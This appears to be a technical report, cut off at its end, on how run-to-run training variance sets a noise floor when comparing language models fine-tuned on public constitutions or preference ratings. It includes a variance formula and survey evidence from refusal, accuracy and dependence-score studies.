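# Run-to-run training variance as a noise floor for comparing collectively fine-tuned language models

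## Collectively fine-tuned models and the question of noise

A collectively fine-tuned model is a language model whose makers have adjusted its behaviour using principles or preference labels gathered from a group of people by a stated procedure. To fine-tune a model, the makers take one that has already learned language from a large body of text (the base model) and train it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change how it responds. They usually assess a collectively fine-tuned model by comparing its answers to test questions with those of a model trained on something else.

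In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) found less social bias in a model trained on principles from a sample of US adults than in one trained on the rules of the AI developer Anthropic. Training involves many random choices, so even two models trained on the same public principles would differ. Suppose a model trained on public principles and one trained on a developer's rules differed by three points on a bias test. If two models trained on the same public principles also differed by three points, the first gap would be weak evidence that the principles made the difference. The noise floor is the size of gap that repeating the training with the same public input would often produce.

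In this report, a run is one complete execution of the training recipe and produces one model. An arm is all the runs trained on the same public input, so a comparison between public and developer principles has two arms, possibly with a single run in each. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. An item is one test question or prompt. A response sample is one of several answers drawn from the same model to the same item. These answers can differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software follows the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely word.

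### From public statements to a constitution

One way to fine-tune a model on public input is to ask people for rules. Participants vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and add their own, for example on Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation. The organisers keep the statements with broad support. Huang and colleagues ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". To calculate this score, software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with the statement, and multiplies the probabilities. With two groups, a statement with 90% agreement in one and 10% in the other scores 0.09, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49. The researchers then merged duplicates and reworded the statements to form a constitution, a list of instructions for choosing between two responses. For example,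 "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The training method comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022) and has two stages. In the first, a model that already follows instructions answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer using one principle, and rewrites it. The researchers collected four such rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in.

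In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the prompt, both responses and a principle, and computes the probability that each response is better. The researchers use these probabilities as labels, together with human labels for helpfulness, to train a preference model that scores responses. During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generates responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. A constitution therefore affects the final model only through several rounds of training, each of which uses text randomly sampled from a model.

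### From ratings to preference pairs

People can also judge particular responses instead of stating rules. Their ratings or choices form a label set, which a label encoding turns into training data, for example by taking the majority vote or keeping every rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five prompt-response pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, of 1 to 14 billion weights, on ratings from different social groups.

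Their main training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a preference model nor reinforcement learning. It works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of the model at the start, x for the prompt, y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the rejected one. The quantity that matters is the margin

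m = log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)],

that is, how much more the training has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The algorithm minimises −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs, where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that sets how strongly the objective holds the model near its starting point. Before the first update m is zero for every pair. As training widens the margin on a pair, that pair contributes less and less to further change.

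Ali and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, a technique from *LoRA* (2021), instead of updating all the weights of their models. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, and only these change during training. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

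Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) stress in *Living constitutions* that the two routes differ politically, because citizens can read a constitution and argue with it, whereas preference data leave the values implicit. The routes also differ statistically, because a result may depend on how someone worded the rules when a constitution is used, and on how someone encoded the ratings when preference data are used.

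### Where chance enters training

The constitutional route adds randomness by design. *Constitutional AI* used 16 principles for the rewrites and another 16 for the judgements, and drew one at random each time because the mixture gave a more robust preference model than a single principle did. Four rewrites of each of 182,831 prompts make 731,324 draws, so each principle comes up about 45,700 times, with a standard deviation of about 207. The overall mix of principles therefore hardly changes between runs of that size, but the principles applied to a given prompt do. In a small replication with 5,000 draws, the mix itself varies proportionally more, because each principle comes up about 312 times with a standard deviation of about 17. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) raised the possibility of averaging each judgement over all the principles, which would remove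 this randomness from the labels, but left it to future work because of the compute required.

Sampling responses adds more variation, which accumulates across training stages. *Constitutional AI* sampled its rewrites at temperature 1. Different rewrites produce a slightly different fine-tuned model, which then generates different response pairs that receive different labels. Standard DPO avoids this accumulation because its response pairs are complete before training begins.

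In both routes, training updates the weights after each batch of examples, so each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Two runs on the same examples in a different order generally end with different weights.

The random initialisation of an adapter also affects training. Let G be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full matrix W₀ + BA. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero, and the first update changes only B. With plain gradient descent and step size η, this update changes the full matrix by −ηGAᵀA. The first update therefore depends on the random matrix A, which differs between seeds. *HRP* (2025) analyses this dependence over the course of training and concludes that the initialisation influences how LoRA converges. How much it affects the model's behaviour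 has to be measured.

Hardware adds variation even when every seed is the same. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between executions. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the last digits. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

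| Source of chance | Constitution and AI judgements | Ratings and DPO | Does the seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle drawn for each rewrite or judgement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Responses sampled during training | Yes | No, the pairs already exist | Only if the computed probabilities are also identical |
| Order of the training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial values of new weights | Yes, if the recipe adds adapters or a new scoring layer | Yes, with LoRA | Yes |
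| Hardware nondeterminism | Yes | Yes | No |

Giving both arms the same seed, as Huang and colleagues did, removes only part of this variation. The random number that selects the seventh principle in one constitution also selects the seventh in the other, which is a different rule. Once the first rewritten answers differ, the word probabilities differ too, and the same random numbers lead to unrelated text. A shared seed removes more of the variation in DPO, where both arms can start from the same adapter values. In either case, it yields only one pair of models, so researchers have to train again with other seeds to measure how much the gap between the arms varies.

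### What rests on these comparisons

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI and ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment with Anthropic, called the outcome a success and listed lower bias first among the results. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, said that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences in downstream model behavior". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the public model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" as pointing the way to more participatory alignment. People can argue for a public say in the rules of AI systems without any bias score, but they need one to claim that this say makes a model less biased, or that one elicitation method (the procedure that gathers and combines people's views) produces a more representative model than another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in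 *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, ask that any claim to represent human disagreement specify whose preferences count and what evidence supports it. When that evidence is a difference between two trained models, it should include run-to-run variation.

Several prominent collective-input projects from 2025 and 2026 have no such gap to examine. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found roughly 80% agreement and adopted some changes to the document, but did not report training a model on the rankings. The input may still affect later models indirectly, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document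 as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants in the same research effort write and rate criteria for good responses, and used the criteria to score GPT-5 family models. Beltoft and colleagues designed a participatory process for writing national constitutions, with Denmark as the example, and tested it by simulation. In the earlier *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) similarly stopped short of fine-tuning. They turned publicly supported objectives into an automatic score for responses and named fine-tuning as a possible use.

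Other studies did train models, so run-to-run noise bears directly on their results. Ali and colleagues report differences of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points between models tuned on the ratings of different social groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) covers four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights, each tuned separately for demographic groups, both by DPO and by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). On the paper's "validation" measure, the DPO-tuned Democrat version scores higher than the Republican version for all four base models. With supervised fine-tuning, the order differs between base models. The Democrat version scores higher than the Republican version with Llama-3.1-8B (2.46 against 1.57) but lower with Qwen2.5-3B (2.48 against 2.92). The two base models may really respond differently to the same group's data, or the reversal may come from chance variation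 between runs. Telling these apart requires several runs for each group on each base model.

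## What a measured gap between two models is made of

Whether a comparison needs repeated training, and how many runs it needs, depends on the claim it has to support, because each claim has its own noise floor. For example, a team might find a three-point gap in bias between a model trained on public principles and one trained on a developer's rules. The team could take this gap as evidence about the two models, the two constitutions, the two bodies of opinion behind them, or two ways of gathering opinion.

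### Four questions about one gap

The narrowest question is whether these two models differ. Answering it requires no retraining, because both models are fixed. The only sources of chance are the choice of items and the sampling of responses, so the team can answer the question by using more items and sampling more responses.

A claim about the two constitutions goes further. It means that the public constitution, exactly as worded, would tend to produce a less biased model whenever someone ran the same recipe on the same base model. One run per constitution cannot show this, so the team needs repeated runs with each one.

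If the claim is about what the public wants, the wording of the constitution is also a source of chance. Huang and colleagues wrote "Choose the response that is most respectful", but another drafter could have written "Choose the response that shows the reader more respect" and been just as faithful to the votes. To show that two bodies of public input differ regardless of wording, the team has to write several constitutions from each and train on all of them. In a study that uses preference labels, the label encoding is the equivalent source of chance.

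The broadest question is whether two elicitation methods, such as voting on statements and rating responses, differ in general. A different thousand participants would have voted differently, so the team also has to recruit new groups and repeat the whole process with each.

Two models can differ even when the same procedure produced them. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a model "artifact" from the "procedure" that created it. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times from scratch with different seeds, and measured how strongly systems built on each model tied pronouns to occupations along gender lines. The bias score averaged 0.368 with one seed and 0.571 with another. If the two models were equally biased, the probability of a gap this large would be 0.009 by their test. The models therefore seem to differ in gender bias,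 even though they came from the same procedure. If they had been trained on different constitutions, a test of the models alone would have made the gap look like an effect of the constitutions.

### Building the variance of the gap

Let D be the measured gap, that is, the average score of one arm minus the average score of the other. Each arm has W wording variants and R runs per variant. Every run answers the same n items and gives K response samples for each. The score of a single answer to item i is then a sum of five parts:

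score = aᵢ + w + r + gᵢ + e

Here aᵢ is the score the arm would average on item i over all the wordings and runs that might have occurred. The wording shifts every item's score by w, and the run shifts it by r. The run shifts the score on item i by a further gᵢ, and sampling a single response shifts it by e. The terms w, r, gᵢ and e each average zero.

The variance of D follows from this by two standard rules. The variance of an average of m independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by m, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

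The first source of variance in the gap is wording. If w has variance σ_W², the W variants in each arm contribute σ_W²/W, for a total of 2σ_W²/W across the two arms.

Each arm contains WR runs in all, so the run shifts contribute 2σ_R²/(WR), where σ_R is the run-to-run standard deviation. It covers every random choice in training if each run draws them all afresh. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) separated two of these choices by training ten models of 1 billion weights that differed only in their initial values and ten that differed only in data order. A team that reshuffles its data but reuses the same initial adapter would probably underestimate σ_R.

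The items contribute σ_I²/n, where σ_I² is the variance of the true gap from item to item. Differences in item difficulty cancel because both arms answer the same items. Suppose the public constitution reduced bias on questions about disability and changed nothing on questions about age. A test that happened to contain many disability items would then exaggerate the overall gap. The term has no factor of 2 because σ_I² is already the variance of a difference between arms, and it does not shrink with more runs because every run answers the same items.

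The term σ_I²/n belongs in the calculation when the claim is about the wider population of questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the claim is about the benchmark alone, the items are fixed and the term drops out. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy in these two cases. NIST found that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

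Runs also differ on particular items without differing overall. One run might give a stereotyped answer to item 17 and a neutral one to item 40, while the next run does the opposite and ends with the same total. These deviations have variance σ_IR² and contribute 2σ_IR²/(WRn). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives an example from image classification. Of 60,000 networks trained in the same way, 36.2% classified one picture correctly and 60.7% another. The share that classified both correctly was 21.83%, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent.

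Response sampling supplies the last term, 2σ_S²/(WRnK), where σ_S² is the average variance between answers that the same model gives to the same item. Together:

Var(D) = 2σ_W²/W + 2σ_R²/(WR) + σ_I²/n + 2σ_IR²/(WRn) + 2σ_S²/(WRnK)

The square root of this variance is the standard error of the gap. When the true gap is zero, a measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in about one study out of twenty.

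Which part of the formula applies depends on the question. For questions about elicitation methods, let G be the number of fresh groups of participants per arm and σ_G² the variance between groups.

| Question | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|
| Do these two models differ? | (σ_I² + 2σ_IR²)/n + 2σ_S²/(nK) |
| Do these two constitutions differ under this recipe? | 2σ_R²/R + σ_I²/n + 2σ_IR²/(Rn) + 2σ_S²/(RnK) |
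| Do these two bodies of public input differ, however worded? | The full formula |
| Do these two elicitation methods differ in general? | 2σ_G²/G + 2σ_W²/(GW) + 2σ_R²/(GWR) + σ_I²/n + 2σ_IR²/(GWRn) + 2σ_S²/(GWRnK) |

The top row matches the variance for a paired comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which is (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n. Miller's ω² is the variance across items of the difference between two models' expected scores. With one run per arm, it combines σ_I² and 2σ_IR², which can't be separated without retraining. Miller's formula has no term for training runs because it applies to two finished models.

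### What the formula leaves out

Both arms have the same variances in this formula. If results vary more under one constitution than the other, the sum of the two arms' variances should replace each 2σ².

The formula also treats the runs in one arm as independent of those in the other. When both arms use the same seeds and their run shifts have correlation ρ, the run term becomes 2σ_R²(1 − ρ)/(WR). Sellam and colleagues pair runs this way when an altered model and its baseline start from the same trained BERT. For models without a common start, they assume a correlation of zero. They consider this cautious because seeds are unlikely to shift the results of two procedures in opposite directions.

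A wording-by-item term, 2σ_IW²/(Wn), is also missing. A rule about respect might change only the answers to insulting prompts, and rewording the rule might change which prompts count as insulting. This term shrinks as n grows, so it is small on a large test. Items that share a template or a passage are a bigger problem in practice, because n related items carry less information than n independent ones.

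Finally, the formula has no term for the evaluation method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists prompts, judges, scoring methods and interactions such as item-by-judge among the sources of error. If a judge model scores every answer two points too high, the error cancels when two models are compared. But a judge that gives higher scores to a style encouraged by only one of the constitutions biases the gap, and more runs will not correct it.

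### Items against runs

The number of items n appears only in the last three terms of the full formula. With unlimited items and response samples, the variance would still be 2σ_W²/W + 2σ_R²/(WR).

In a hypothetical study, the wording is fixed, so the wording term drops out, and σ_R is 2 points. With one model from each arm and one sampled response per item, the paired difference has a standard deviation of 50 points across items. Two models with similar totals would produce this standard deviation if every answer scored either 0 or 100 and they disagreed on a quarter of the items.

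With one run per arm and 2,500 items, the runs contribute 2 × 2² = 8 to the variance and the items contribute 50²/2,500 = 1, so the standard error is √9, or 3.0 points. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 would cut the items' contribution to 0.25 but leave the runs' contribution at 8.

| Runs per arm | Items | Variance from runs | Variance from items and samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
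| 1 | 2,500 | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.87 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 8 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.25 to 1 | 1.5 to 1.73 |

The bottom row gives a range because averaging over four runs removes only some of the item variance. The item part would fall to 0.25 if the 50 points came entirely from peculiarities of single runs and response samples, and would stay at 1 if they came entirely from real variation in the gap, so the standard error is at most 1.73. Two models on 10,000 items and eight models on 2,500 items both produce 20,000 answers to grade. The second design requires six more training runs but gives a much more precise estimate.

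For the study with one run per arm and 2,500 items, a standard error calculated from the items alone would be 1.0 point. This leaves out the run shift, which adds the same amount to every paired difference and so moves their average without changing their spread. An item-level test would therefore declare any gap above 1.96 points significant. If the two constitutions had identical effects, the gap would still vary with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and about 51% of such studies would report a significant difference. With 10,000 items, the share would rise to about 73%. The two models do differ, and a test with more items detects this more reliably, but the difference is not evidence about the constitutions.

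Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging over items reduces a random influence only if it acts on each item independently. Response sampling meets this condition, but the training seed does not. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. An item-level test found significant differences in more of these pairs than expected by chance on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and in fewer than expected on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending to a passage. How inaccurate an item-level test is therefore depends on the behaviour being measured.

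Wang nevertheless objects to using the spread between training seeds as the standard of significance, because scores on a fixed set of items don't show how the models would have scored on other items. The objection is sound, and a result from Sellam and colleagues shows that leaving out either source of variation can make a difference look more significant than it is. They compared two ways of training BERT on text with swapped gender pronouns, using 25 models for each, and found that the bias scores differed by about 0.06. The p-value was 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between seeds and 0.053 when they allowed only for variation between the 60 occupations on the test. When they allowed for both, it was 0.132, too high to conclude that the methods differ.

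The case for more runs also depends on σ_R being large. If it were 0.2 points in the example instead of 2, going from 2,500 to 10,000 items would cut the standard error from 1.04 to 0.57, and extra runs would achieve little. Jordan found this situation in standard image training, where the networks' underlying quality hardly varied between runs, although their test scores did.

Jordan's method for telling the two apart would also work for language models. The observed variance of test scores between runs overestimates σ_R² because it also includes σ_IR²/n and any noise from response sampling. The correction is the variance of each item's result between runs, averaged over the items and divided by n, which is how much the test score would vary if the items moved independently. Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying the difference by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate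 of σ_R².

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points before the correction and 0.21 after it. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. In both cases the correction removed a component with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so nearly all the larger model's extra instability was a shift across the whole test. More test items would have reduced the smaller model's variation but hardly changed the larger model's.

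Jordan also found more underlying variation when the test images differed in kind from the training images. Bias tests usually differ in kind from the prompts used in fine-tuning, which is a reason not to assume that σ_R is negligible for collectively fine-tuned models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in one LoRA recipe, training variance was roughly twice as large as the error from sampling 1,000 items. It describes reruns with new seeds as the experiment's control condition, since they show what differences arise when only the seed changes.

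### The objection that users meet only one model

One view is that only the narrowest question matters, because a developer normally releases one model and the runs it might have trained instead affect nobody. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), an article on automated essay marking, makes this argument explicitly. It calls a deployed scoring system "a frozen realization of the training procedure" and treats training randomness as uncertainty about development, not as measurement error. Its analysis therefore uses a single seed, though the article says that seeds could be included as a further condition.

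This is reasonable for essay marking, because a candidate wants to know whether the system in use marks fairly. It is equally reasonable for a developer choosing which of two finished models to release, because the developer would learn nothing about either model from further runs.

Claims about public input, such as the one in Anthropic's policy memo, predict what will happen when someone repeats the process. Retraining alone changes the result, so the prediction is uncertain by at least that much. Even the original developer faces this uncertainty when it applies the same constitution to its next model, and a new base model adds variation that the formula does not cover.

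With one run per arm, a team can still report that its public model scored lower on bias than its other model, which is enough for someone choosing between the two. But a government deciding whether to hold a similar consultation also needs to know how much the gap could differ with new participants, a newly drafted constitution and a new training run.

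## How much behaviour changes when training is repeated

Few studies repeat a fine-tuning run often enough to show how much its results vary. In those that do, the standard deviation between runs ranges from under half a percentage point to about nine points. Much of this range comes from differences in what the studies measured, since even the same three models can have similar scores on one measure and very different scores on another.

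### Refusing harmful requests

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base models Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions that contained no safety questions. They trained five LoRA models with different seeds for each combination of base model and dataset. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they gave every model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

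For Llama-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points. This was the widest range among 40 combinations of base model, dataset, epoch and sampling temperature, so the typical spread was smaller.

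The study's main result was clear despite this noise. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the rate at which the model fulfilled harmful requests. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

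Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured refusals on a larger scale. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data ("data recipes"), they used three base models of 1 billion weights, trained on the same data from different pretraining seeds. They then gave each base model the same safety training (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO) twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a judge model identified the refusals.

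The models' average non-refusal rates varied for three reasons:

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the later safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A single model's rate estimated the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, which combines variation from the pretraining run and the safety-training seed. If their shares of the variance are in the ratio 32 to 19, the safety-training seed alone produces a standard deviation of 3.44 × √(19/51), or about 2.1 points. This figure is approximate because the researchers corrected the shares for the judge's errors but did not correct the standard error.

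For a study that applies DPO to public ratings, 2.1 points is a reasonable first guess at σ_R for a refusal rate. It may be too low if the study uses LoRA, because the initial adapter values then vary as well as the order of the examples.

### A DPO study with almost no spread

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, found much less variation. They trained seven base models on mathematical problems with standard DPO and a new version of it, using three seeds for each. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the new version beat standard DPO by roughly five points.

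A low learning rate could explain this. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the later phase of training. LoRA studies often use much higher rates, such as the 2 × 10⁻⁴ in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, although rates for adapters and for full weights are not directly comparable.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the design. Each test has 150 problems, so each correct answer adds 0.67 points. A standard deviation of 0.4 points would mean that two runs tied and the third differed by one problem. The untrained models answered without random sampling, so their scores should be multiples of 0.67. One reported score is 64.2%, but 96 correct answers give 64.0% and 97 give 64.7%.

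The significance tests raise a similar problem. All 21 comparisons between the two versions of DPO have p-values below 0.0001, each from three pairs of runs. To get a p-value that small from three pairs, the average difference must be about 100 times its standard error. For the base model Qwen3 on one evaluation, the two versions differed by 5.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. These figures cannot produce such a small p-value, even if a shared seed made both versions' scores rise and fall exactly together. The study is therefore weak evidence that DPO gives nearly the same model every time.

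### Each score has its own floor

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained it three times with LoRA, changing only the seed, which set the initial adapter values and the order of the data. They then had each model answer the same Greek questions without random sampling.

| Score | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
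|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic questions | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Length of the written reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 |
| Share of the reasoning in Greek | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Overall accuracy varied by 7.7 points. Before this test, the researchers had spent weeks comparing ways of selecting data and arranging the training, and every difference they had found was smaller than this variation. The additional runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

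The language of the reasoning did not change between seeds, partly because a share of 1.00 cannot go any higher. The length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability because it could have moved in either direction. It varied by 20 words between seeds, and training reduced it from the base model's median of 1,010 words by more than 40 times that amount. In overall accuracy, however, the two better runs differed from the base model's score of 77.2 by less than the variation between seeds.

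Each score therefore has its own noise floor. A team that finds its refusal rate is stable across runs still has to measure separately how much its bias score varies.

An effect smaller than the spread between runs can still be real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, because it was based on 15 separately trained models. Their estimate of the noise is less certain, since it comes from only three overall scores, which have a standard deviation of 4.4 points (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7).

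### When an occasional run fails

Two of the three Greek runs scored about 76, and the third scored well below them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail in this way. Three runs are too few to establish the rate, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. But a team would interpret a gap in scores differently if it came from an occasional failed run rather than ordinary variation.

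Suppose a recipe scores 76 two times out of three and 68.5 otherwise. Two runs of this recipe will differ by 7.5 points 44% of the time and otherwise match. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would produce a gap of at least 7.5 points only about 13% of the time, so a team that assumed one would underestimate how often retraining alone produces a large gap. A team that ran the recipe three times might also miss the problem, because all three runs would score 76 about 30% of the time, making the noise floor look close to zero.

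Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced some of the instability to a change in how the model used the answer "unknown". The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, a new seed reduced the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. Scores on a bias test that offers "cannot be determined" as an answer could shift in the same way if a new seed makes the model choose that answer more or less often.

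Teams that decide to discard failed runs after seeing the scores can remove whichever runs weaken their preferred conclusion. A rule set in advance, such as excluding any model that ignores the requested answer format in 30% of cases, prevents this. But if one constitution makes failures more common than another, the failure rate is itself an effect of the constitution, and excluding the failures would hide it. Reporting the results both with and without the failed runs lets readers see how much the findings depend on the exclusion rule.

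### An effect that changes sign

Constitutional AI uses reinforcement learning, which involves more random sampling than DPO. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times for each of two rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide, after some written reasoning, whether to speak or stay silent. One reward depended only on correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision.

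The researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the final decision. They cut the reasoning off halfway in one condition and replaced it with neutral filler text in another. Their dependence score is the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the shortened reasoning. A positive score means that half of the original reasoning preserved the model's original decision more often than the filler did.

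| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

All six scores were statistically significant in tests that compared decisions on the same items. For the first reward, the negative score had p = 0.0015 and the largest positive score had p < 0.000001. Two teams that each trained one model with this reward could therefore have published opposite conclusions, both apparently well supported.

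When the run is the unit of comparison, as Mendi and Bent recommend, the two rewards differ by 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, which is no evidence of a difference. The first reward's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.091 against 0.024 for the second. But three runs per reward are too few to show that the second produces more consistent models, because a gap in spread this large would arise about 13% of the time even if the two rewards were equally variable.

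The same problem affects research on the internals of models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) discusses a study by Nasermoghadasi that looked for internal features associated with a change in training. In that study, 146 features passed a strict significance threshold, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

### Whether the test set is to blame

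These spreads may reflect the tests more than the models, as Jordan found in standard image classification. Jordan also proved that some variation on a finite test is unavoidable.

The proof relies on a property called class-wise calibration. Roughly, if 70% of training runs label a set of pictures as cats, about 70% of those pictures really are cats. Consider a test with two classes and an item that a share q of runs assigns to the first class. By calibration, the item belongs to that class with probability q, so a randomly chosen run gets it wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of the item's result between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. Averaged over n items, the test score must therefore have a variance between runs of at least

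error rate / 2n.

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 items, the standard deviation is at least 0.7 points, even if no run is better than any other.

This guarantee applies to tests with correct labels. Refusal rates and opinion scores are not measured against such labels, so calibration cannot predict how much they vary between training runs. Much of that variation could still come from the finite size of the test set.

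For a yes-or-no score with average p, variation on individual items and random sampling of responses can together produce a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). In the widest case found by Fraser and colleagues, p is about 0.775 and n is 440, so this limit is 2.0 points, while the observed standard deviation is 3.9 points. Subtracting the variances gives a rough estimate, from the published numbers, that a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points is not explained by these two sources.

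The table gives similar estimates for the other studies. The estimate for the Greek models treats the researchers' figure of ±3.4 points, for the error from sampling 1,000 items, as a 95% interval. The estimates for the dependence scores are calculated back from the p-values. All figures are in percentage points.

| Study and score | Standard deviation between runs | Most that items and sampling could contribute | Least that remains |
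|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, harmful requests fulfilled, widest case | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, overall accuracy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Chang and colleagues, non-refusal rate, safety-training seed | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Mendi and Bent, dependence score, first reward | 9.1 | 2.1 | 8.9 |

By these estimates, the finite test set accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance in any of the four cases. The estimates are rough, because three of them are based on three to five runs and the first comes from the widest of many spreads. They still suggest that the runs differ in their overall behaviour, as Jordan also found for the larger of the two BERT models.

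Jordan's image experiments also show that average accuracy is a poor guide to how much runs vary. Removing 80% of the training images lowered average accuracy about as much as removing data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), but the runs without augmentation varied far more. Two fine-tuning recipes that produce equally capable models could likewise have different noise floors.

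### Why a shared seed does not remove the noise

Researchers sometimes give both arms the same seed, hoping that any remaining difference comes from the treatment. This may not work, because there are good reasons to doubt that a given seed shifts the score in the same way whatever the training data.

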